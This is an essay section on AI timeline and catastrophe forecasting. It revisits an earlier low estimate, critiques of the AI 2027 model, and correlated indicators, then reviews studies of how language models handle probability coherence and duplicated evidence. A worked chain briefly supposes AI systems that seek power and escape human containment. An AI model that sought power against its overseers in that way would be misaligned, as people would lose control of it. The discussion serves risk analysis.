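By December 2026, much of the reasoning behind the low technical estimates was out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could master skilled work without the decades of practice that people need. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI that never had decades of practice completing very large software engineering projects when the results are easy to check.

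The cost of computing has also fallen much faster than they expected. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold reduction would take four and a half years. This is strong evidence that algorithms can provide most of the savings, but it doesn't settle the cost step, because the newest and most capable models can remain expensive while older abilities become cheap.

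The paper predicted that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a model by 2030. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That money isn't for a single model, so the prediction could still come true, but the commitment shows that investors will pay for construction on this scale.

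Here is how the total might change. The new numbers are only illustrations:

| Step | In 2023 | Illustration for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 80% |
| Cost | 16% | 60% |
| Robots | 60% | 60% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 70% |
| No delay from any of the five causes | 38% | 60% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 9.7% |

None of the new estimates is above 80%, but the overall probability is 24 times higher. The estimates for algorithms and fast learning are also no longer independent, since the same AI systems are evidence for both.

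### A forecast that adds durations

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply problems, so it leaves out most of what the last five steps above cover.

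The simpler of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR records how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. In early 2025, the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that this length was doubling every four and a half months. Lifland estimated that it would have to reach ten years, while Jurkovic estimated a month and a half.

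Lifland gives more weight to the second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people work on for up to eight hours. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. These are medians, in months of progress at the speed of 2024:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
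|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Finally, the simulation shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

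A forecast that omits a gap AI still has to close gives too early a date, whereas omitting a route makes a chain's product too low. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people have historically discovered new gaps once AI closed the ones they had listed. One reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, with the concession that people once thought AI would need general intelligence to play chess well. The model's row for anything else allows for unlisted gaps, and it accounts for much of the difference between Lifland and FutureSearch.

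### What correlation does to a sum

If one gap takes longer than expected, the others probably will too. Lifland and Jurkovic allow for this by drawing the seven lengths with a correlation of 0.7. A smaller example shows the effect. Suppose there are two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 14 months:

| | Independent | Always equally long |
|---|---|---|
| Possible totals, in months | 2, 4, 6, 15, 17 or 28 | 2, 6 or 28 |
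| Mean | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | 8.1 | 11.4 |
| Median | 15 | 6 |
| Chance of finishing within 6 months | 44% | 67% |
| Chance of taking 28 months | 11% | 33% |

The mean is 12 months whether or not the gaps are correlated, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Positive correlation widens the spread because when one gap is long, the others tend to be long too, so they offset each other less. For seven gaps with equal spreads, a correlation of 0.7 makes the standard deviation of the total 2.3 times as large as it would be under independence. In a chain of probabilities, by contrast, a shared cause that makes all the stages more likely together raises the mean of the product.

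Correlation can still move the median. In the example, the median falls from 15 months to 6 because each gap is usually short but occasionally very long. The gaps in the AI 2027 model are skewed in the same way. Lifland's range for working without feedback, for instance, runs from 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6. Correlation therefore tends to bring the model's median date forward while also making very late dates more likely.

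### Whether the model counts a speed-up twice

The model includes two kinds of acceleration. The first is that each doubling of task length may take 10% less time than the one before, to which Lifland gives a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. One reason to expect this is that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The second is that AI helps researchers work faster, which the model applies in every simulation.

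The physicist and blogger titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. One complaint was that even the simulations labeled "exponential", in which doublings should take a constant time, speed up because of AI's help with research. The two causes of speedup are different, so this isn't double counting in itself, and Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note that the 45% and 40% don't include AI's help. But the evidence for the two causes could overlap. Lifland and Jurkovic cite task lengths doubling every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with every seven months over 2019–2025, and AI's help may have contributed to the faster doubling. The overlap is probably small, because Jurkovic thought AI had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster by then.

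titotal also identified a more likely case of double counting. For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic reduced the doubling time from about 4.5 months to about 3, partly because doublings might already have become faster by the time AI mastered RE-Bench. But the simulation also uses the 3-month doubling time in runs where doublings never get faster. Closing the first gap takes about five doublings, so those runs allow 15 months for it instead of 23. Lifland and Jurkovic had other reasons for part of the reduction, so the error is smaller than eight months.

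If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5 / 0.1). The model would therefore predict a superhuman coder within 45 months even if today's AI could do only tasks that take a billionth of a second. Lifland answers that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting length should also give a lower probability to accelerating doublings. His answer is fair for absurd starting points, but the 45-month limit also applies to realistic ones. The choice of 10%, which originally had no range of uncertainty, therefore strongly affected the predicted date.

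Finally, titotal ran the formula for how much AI speeds up research backwards in time and found that it implied much slower progress in 2022 than the forecasters believed. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in that formula. The simulation applied exponential growth to the whole speed of research, when it should have applied it only to the extra speed that AI adds. If research starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and ends at 8.5 times, it should be at 1.87 times halfway through, but the code gave 3.06. The error made Lifland's median about nine months too early. The intended formula also removes the problem with 2022, because running it backwards brings the speed close to normal and never below it.

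### The replies and the newer model

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model well, and they dropped one argument for accelerating doublings. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and asked critics to offer a better forecast. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the challenge, but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

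The objection about past data is strongest when one short trend determines the result, as in the first method. Even the best available forecast can deserve little confidence, though it is reasonable to ask for a better model.

The forecasts moved later even before the critique appeared. In May 2025, after comments from another reader, Lifland changed how the model handles diminishing returns to research and made several smaller corrections:

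| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend in task length | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmark and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

These results come from the models alone. In April 2025 Lifland's overall median, which allowed for wars, economic trouble and other outside factors, was already 2030.

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the older model, largely because its estimate of how much AI will speed up research before then is lower. Adding that delay to the two benchmark-and-gaps medians above gives a date of roughly 2032 to 2035. By August 2026, when Lifland discussed the original forecast on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), the group had also released a newer project, *AI 2040*.

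At least three of the mistakes that Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge made the forecast date too early: the error in the speed-up formula, the argument they dropped, and a miscalculation of how long it would take AI to become cheap and fast. People may be slower to notice an error when the result agrees with what they expect. Errors in the same direction add up, so an author should look especially hard for mistakes that support the conclusion.

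### Four indicators with one main cause

People who expect transformative AI soon often cite four trends. Each has strong recent evidence:

- **Benchmark indices.** Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. The previous record was 169.
- **Length of tasks.** Redwood Research expects the tasks that AI can do with 90% reliability to take people hours or days, at least for software work that is easy to check and needs no new ideas.
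- **Revenue.** Fortune reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.
- **Computing power.** The same article reports the $895 billion in commitments.

More computing power produces better models, which score higher on benchmarks and complete longer tasks. Customers pay for those abilities, and the revenue helps companies buy more computing power. A single new model can therefore improve the first three indicators within weeks. If investors stopped paying for data centers, all four would probably weaken together, and their decline should count as one piece of evidence, not four.

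The first two measures also both tend to rely on tasks with answers that a computer can check, because tests are easier to build from them. Companies can also train AI most easily on these tasks. If AI is improving much faster at them than at everything else, both measures will exaggerate how close it is to doing every job. Revenue can help here, because customers also pay for work that is hard to score, but it can mislead too, since companies may buy tools that turn out not to be worth the price.

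Consider the claim that by 2035 AI will outperform top professionals in every desk job. Suppose an author starts at 20% and thinks that each indicator, taken alone, would double the odds. Multiplying four factors of 2 gives 16, which raises the probability to 80%. To avoid counting the shared cause four times, the author should start with computing power and ask how much each of the others adds:

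| Indicator, given the ones above it | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows quickly | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Benchmark indices keep rising | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| AI completes longer tasks | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Revenue grows quickly | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| All four | 49% | 10.5% | 4.6 |

With these invented numbers, the probability rises to 54%, and the four indicators provide as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones. The effective-number formula from earlier also gives 2.2 if the correlation between the indicators is 0.27. The most useful fifth indicator would be one that could easily have stayed flat while computing power grew, such as how well AI does physical work.

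Both methods in the AI 2027 forecast extend the trend in task length, so the forecast's date partly reflects that trend. An author who has already used the trend risks counting some of the same information twice by adding the forecast as further evidence.

The indicators must count as evidence in both directions. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion showed that informed investors didn't expect transformative AGI by 2043. If that valuation is evidence against transformative AGI by 2043, quarterly revenue of four times that amount is evidence for it.

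### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates than the AI 2027 model. In April and May, the institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

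The assumption makes these dates earlier. If an expert gives an 80% chance that AI reaches the milestone this century, a median of 2050 that assumes it does means only a 40% chance by 2050. The milestone is also much harder to reach than superhuman coding, because a single occupation in which AI lags is enough to delay it. Someone could expect full automation of coding in 2033 and the panel's milestone in 2050 without contradiction, if they also thought that automated coding would only modestly speed up progress in other fields.

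Much of the large gap between the panel's dates and the paper's 0.4% for 2043 also comes from forecasting different events. The panel's milestone doesn't require robots, a cost below $25 an hour or enough chips to replace a large part of the workforce. Keeping only the paper's probabilities for algorithms and fast learning gives 24% by 2043, or 9% if all five causes of delay still apply. Both figures are still lower than the panel's medians imply, but no longer by a factor of a hundred.

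The panelists had already seen years of rising scores, longer tasks, higher revenue and more computing power. An author who starts from their dates should therefore adjust only for what has happened since May 2026, such as the record score in November, and only to the extent that it exceeded the panelists' expectations. Multiplying in the full history of all four trends would count most of that evidence twice.

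## Whether language models avoid these errors

An author can ask a language model to supply the probabilities in an estimate or to check a finished estimate. In tests from 2026, the best models' answers came close to following the rules of probability when the models were given every number they needed. These models also combined copied reports correctly when told how the reports depended on one another. They were less consistent when the evidence was described only in words, as it usually is in prompts about AI risk, and smaller or older models often counted one report several times. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

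### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

Researchers can find some mistakes in a model's probabilities without knowing the right answers, because certain combinations of numbers are impossible. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, and a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Probabilities are called coherent if they obey these and all the other rules of probability, including the chain rule.

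Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They asked for the probabilities of A, of B, and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". One of their tests relies on the fact that "A or B" happens either because A does or because B does without A:

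P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

On average the models' answers gave totals above zero, as people's answers do. The larger models were more coherent, but none was fully so.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, pull every answer toward the middle of the scale, though they accept that random noise could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a model moves each probability a fifth of the way toward 50%, and is asked about five routes to catastrophe that can't happen together, each with a true probability of 2%. It will give each route 11.6%, and the total will be 58% instead of 10%. In a chain of likely stages, the same shift makes the product too low, as it does when people favor middling numbers.

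Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten rules to test eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, and asked each related question separately. An answer failed if it broke a rule at least as badly as giving an event 50% and its negation 60%. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed five of the tests:

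| Rule | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% | 53% |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 23% |
| Chain rule for two events | 41% | 66% |
| Chain rule for three events | 30% | 54% |

The conjunction test has the fewest failures here partly because it is easy to pass. A model could give A 60%, B 55% and both together 50% without failing it. But if it also gives B a 40% chance given A, the chain rule requires 24% for both, so 50% is far too high. An author who wants to multiply a model's answers should therefore test whether they follow the chain rule.

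Newer models are more coherent, but they vary a lot. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities, as in the earlier example of two tickets that cost $105 and return $100. They showed 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked 14 questions about its next daily return, each in a separate session. In one case OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave 40.0% to a small fall, 38.3% to a small rise and 81.7% to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to only 78.3%, so a bettor could make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

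Irrelevant details, such as a note from the user that read "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. Adding a real news headline about the company also made them less coherent, even though it gave the model more information. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the answers were almost perfectly coherent.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models obeyed the law of total probability, which combines the chain rule with the fact that a claim Z is either true or false:

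P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z)

In one example, X is that a textile plant closes and Z is that a newspaper reporting on it is careful. There is a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it isn't, so the overall chance of closure is 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session and compared each model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

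The gaps were larger for claims with several parts, all of which had to be true. Some prompts gave exact figures for how reliable the sources were, while others used phrases such as "almost always correct". This table converts the average gaps to percentage points for a probability near 50%:

| Model | Prompt gives exact figures | Prompt uses words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 6 |
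| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 19 |

Questions about AI risk resemble those in the last column, since nobody can put an exact figure on how reliable an alignment method is. On these claims, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower, so one standard correction can't fix the gap for all models.

### Whether coherent models forecast better

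More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). However, the models' Brier scores were close together, and the training data of several models may have included the outcomes.

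Paleka and colleagues found that some tests predict accuracy much better than others. Failures of the two-event chain rule correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the test comparing a claim with its negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so models that did worse on this test were, if anything, slightly more accurate on news questions. Part of any positive correlation arises because a generally better model does better at both the tests and forecasting.

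Making a model's answers coherent doesn't make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit one another. If the model gave a claim 50% and its negation 60%, the forecaster would move them to about 45% and 55%. These adjustments improved coherence on the rule they used, but didn't reliably improve it on other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. The adjustments add no information about the event, and even a model that answers 50% to every question gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%. Training may do more. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small models gradually became more coherent when they trained on text they had generated.

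Incoherence is more useful as a warning that a particular answer may be wrong. In Potash's study, direct answers that differed greatly from the figures implied by the model's separate answers had an average error two to five times that of answers that matched closely. This is partly unavoidable, because two very different numbers can't both be right. The gap doesn't show which number to trust, and the implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model. Multiplying a model's estimates for each stage therefore won't necessarily give a better estimate than asking for the total.

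Unlike accuracy, the coherence of an AI risk forecast can be tested before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about daily stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times GPT-OSS-120B's figure for the next day. Passing such a test would rule out some errors in a forecast for 2070, but a model could still pass it and be badly wrong about AI.

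### Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule also limits how a probability may change. The order in which someone learns two facts shouldn't affect the probability they reach, and they shouldn't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. If a claim now has a probability of 20%, and there is an even chance that a test will raise it to 30%, the other result must lower it to 10%. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, reports that language models only partly meet these requirements. For instance, their predictions can change when a user reorders the examples in a prompt.

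Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which, in each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to an imaginary customer and then sees which one the customer chose. An ideal Bayesian assistant would consider every possible set of preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each choice, it would give more weight to the preferences that explain that choice.

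They compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2 that an earlier team had trained. One learned from the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other learned from the flights customers really preferred. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model did little better than chance, which is one in three. Training on correct answers probably worked less well because nobody can know the customer's preferences early in a conversation, so the model learns less about what the evidence supports from the correct answer than from the assistant's best guess.

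The flight task has a known set of preferences, and each preference determines exactly what the customer will choose. For AI risk, nobody can build the ideal assistant, because that would require knowing how probable each finding would be if alignment were hard and how probable it would be if alignment were easy. A model that updates well on flights could still use poor Bayes factors for research on AI.

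Models can also react to information that should make no difference. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that coincidental evidence affected two measures of a model's confidence much as good evidence did. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence on most of the measures. An author who gives a model a long file of background reading can't assume that the irrelevant parts won't affect its answer.

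### Copied and reworded evidence

Several studies in 2026 directly tested whether models update again on repeated evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source ranged from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies), and the prompt included all the figures needed to calculate the exact answer.

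Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of that answer in nearly all of the 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to reports that agreed. The table shows how three agreeing reports from one source change a starting probability of 50%. The last column gives the probability that Haiku's average weighting implies.

| Correlation between reports | Number of independent reports they are worth | Correct probability | Haiku's weighting |
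|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 79% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 86% |

In the last row, Haiku counted three copies almost as if they were three independent reports. Gemma 3, an older open model, gave three copies the weight of more than five independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the evidence too little weight and often just repeated the starting probability.

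In a further test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with an exact or reworded copy of another. Opus and Sol treated the two kinds of copy alike, and they adjusted their estimates by the right amount when the replacement was a new report. In an exploratory run, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, and Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, compared with all 998 when it had the figures. These misses weren't reasoning errors, because Opus couldn't have known the exact figure, but an author who asks a model about published AI research won't have that figure to give it either.

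Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers worse. Haiku's typical error fell from 18 percentage points to 3 when the reports were copies, but rose from 12 points to 21 when they were independent. The errors of Opus and Sol rose from almost nothing to 21 points in the independent case, because the instruction led them to ignore good evidence. The instruction would be too strict for most research on AI, since three experiments by one laboratory provide more evidence than one experiment reported three times.

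The problem is worse when models have to work out for themselves where the reports came from. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four older models false claims about invented people. They varied how many news outlets reported each claim and whether the reports used the same text. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true:

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
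|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three reworded versions | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated copies as confirmation, and the note changed their answers little. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. It accepted about 64% of the claims when given one report. If the note had only canceled the effect of the extra copies, Pro would have accepted about 64% again, but it accepted none. Metales and colleagues report that the models treated true claims about invented people in nearly the same way, so the note made Pro reject true claims too.

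Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different words, and still accepted 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. Without the note, its response wasn't clearly a mistake, since a reader might also have thought the reports were independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can always get this right from the content and reliability of the reports alone. Suppose two reports support a claim that had a 50% probability beforehand, and each report is right 80% of the time. The correct probability is now 80% if the second report is a copy and 94% if it is independent. The two cases can look identical, so the author has to tell the model where the evidence came from.

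Comparing texts won't always reveal a copy. Metales and colleagues used phrase-matching software, which linked about 19% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet but found none of the copies that language models had reworded. A news site's summary of an AI safety experiment may share hardly any phrases with the original paper, so the author needs to trace each item to the study behind it.

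Some models become less confident when evidence is repeated. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, presented studies supporting a claim as a network of linked entries. A model could reach one study by a single path or by five, for example through its results, its conclusion and a table. The models gave these average probabilities to the claims:

| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, one path each |
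|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 72% | 80% |

Qwen3-4B responded to one study presented five times almost as it did to five different studies. The smallest model did not respond to either repetition or new evidence, so an author should test how a model responds to each.

Asking a model how many separate sources it has seen can't replace this test. Qwen3-8B counted five sources when there was only one, yet it lowered its probability. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a different mismatch in medicine, where models could recognize, as a separate task, that several papers came from one clinical trial but still gave those papers too much weight. It also cites a finding that repeating a point in new words can persuade a model more than separate supporting documents do.

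None of these experiments included questions about AI catastrophe. But they show that the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the prompt, so an author who plans to use a model needs to test it on their own evidence.

### Why ten answers are not ten opinions

An author who asks a model the same question ten times and averages the answers will reduce random variation, but not any error the answers share. If the evidence supports 20% and the answers range from 4% to 6%, their average will be about 5% however many the author collects.

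Some models' answers vary little when the same question is repeated. When Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were the same every time, and averaging made them only slightly more coherent. Rewording the question can reveal more variation. Potash found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, so averaging over several wordings should help. More of Gemini's errors stayed the same across wordings, and averaging would not remove those.

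If the errors in ten answers have a correlation of 0.5, the answers are worth 1.8 independent ones, according to the earlier formula for the effective number of findings. If the correlation is 0.9, they are worth only 1.1.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Shao and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differ. The earlier finding that programs written by different AI models fail the same tests is further evidence of shared errors. Companies train their models on much of the same text, which may include the same arguments about AI risk and published values of p(doom). A model that gives 5% may partly be repeating Carlsmith's estimate or surveys of experts, which the author may already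 have used.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models can share a search tool or generated text, which also makes their answers less independent. The paper reports that a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer if it already found that answer plausible. Letting models discuss a question before they answer could therefore strengthen a mistake they share.

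Majority voting has the same weakness. If eleven models each answered 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and made independent errors, the majority would be right 92% of the time. If they all failed on the same 30% of questions, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, and adding more models wouldn't help. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves more generally that if a shared cause can make most voters wrong at once, some errors will remain however many voters there are.

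Even so, Andrews and Sarkar cite several studies, including *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which groups of models forecast about as well as groups of people. This supports averaging across different models, since each has some errors of its own. But it doesn't show that the models' errors are independent, so an author should pool their answers, as with experts who have read the same articles, rather than multiply them as if each were new evidence. The studies also had to use questions with known outcomes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether success on such questions carries over to AI risk applies to models too.

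### A procedure for using a model

The steps below use the chain from earlier sections, in which developers build AI that can plan better than human institutions (A), some of these systems seek power (B), and people fail to contain them (C).

1. Ask each question in a new session. State the event, the date and every condition in full, and leave out the model's earlier answers and your own guess. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, a note giving the user's gut feeling of 70% was among the additions that reduced coherence most. Use three wordings of each question to see how much the answer varies. Let the model reason before it answers. When Shao and colleagues told Haiku not to show its reasoning, the number of answers that matched the exact one fell from 375 to 75 out of 998, though they also ran this version later. Among models that do reason, Potash found no sign that reasoning for longer makes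 the answers more coherent.

2. Test the chain rule. Suppose the model gives the chain's original numbers, including 25% for C, so the product is 6%. In another session, it gives 14% for all three together, and rewording that question moves the answer only between 12% and 16%. The wording then doesn't explain the gap. Now ask for C without mentioning A or B. If the answer is still 25%, the model may have ignored the conditions, which is the weak updating that Yudkowsky warned about. Asking all the questions in one session would probably make the numbers agree, but it would also hide this problem.

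3. Feed in a duplicate. Give the model your file of evidence and record its answer. In a new session, add a reworded copy of one item and say which study it comes from. Then replace the copy with a finding from an unrelated study. Only the unrelated finding should move the number. Run each version several times, so that you don't mistake random variation for an effect. If the copy raises the answer from 20% to 27%, the model has treated it as new evidence with a Bayes factor of about 1.5. Four such copies in a file would multiply the odds by about 5. If the model fails, merge the duplicates yourself instead of telling it to count every source once.

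4. Do the arithmetic in code. Ask the model for conditional probabilities or Bayes factors, and let a short program combine them. This prevents mistakes such as Robins's multiplication of a probability by a factor meant for odds. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system in which a model rates, from 0 to 10, how typical a new observation would be if a claim were true and if it were false, taking the earlier evidence into account. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds. The summary that the model reads leaves out the current probability, so that this number can't influence its ratings. Code can't correct a poor rating, but it makes it easy to change one and see how much the total moves.

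5. Enter the result in the ledger of evidence once, however many sessions or models produced it. Publish both the product and the direct answer if they still disagree. If a second model is available, ask it to look for missing routes, shared causes and items that come from the same study, without showing it the first model's probabilities. The author can check a missing route by reading the argument for it, even if both models learned from the same text.
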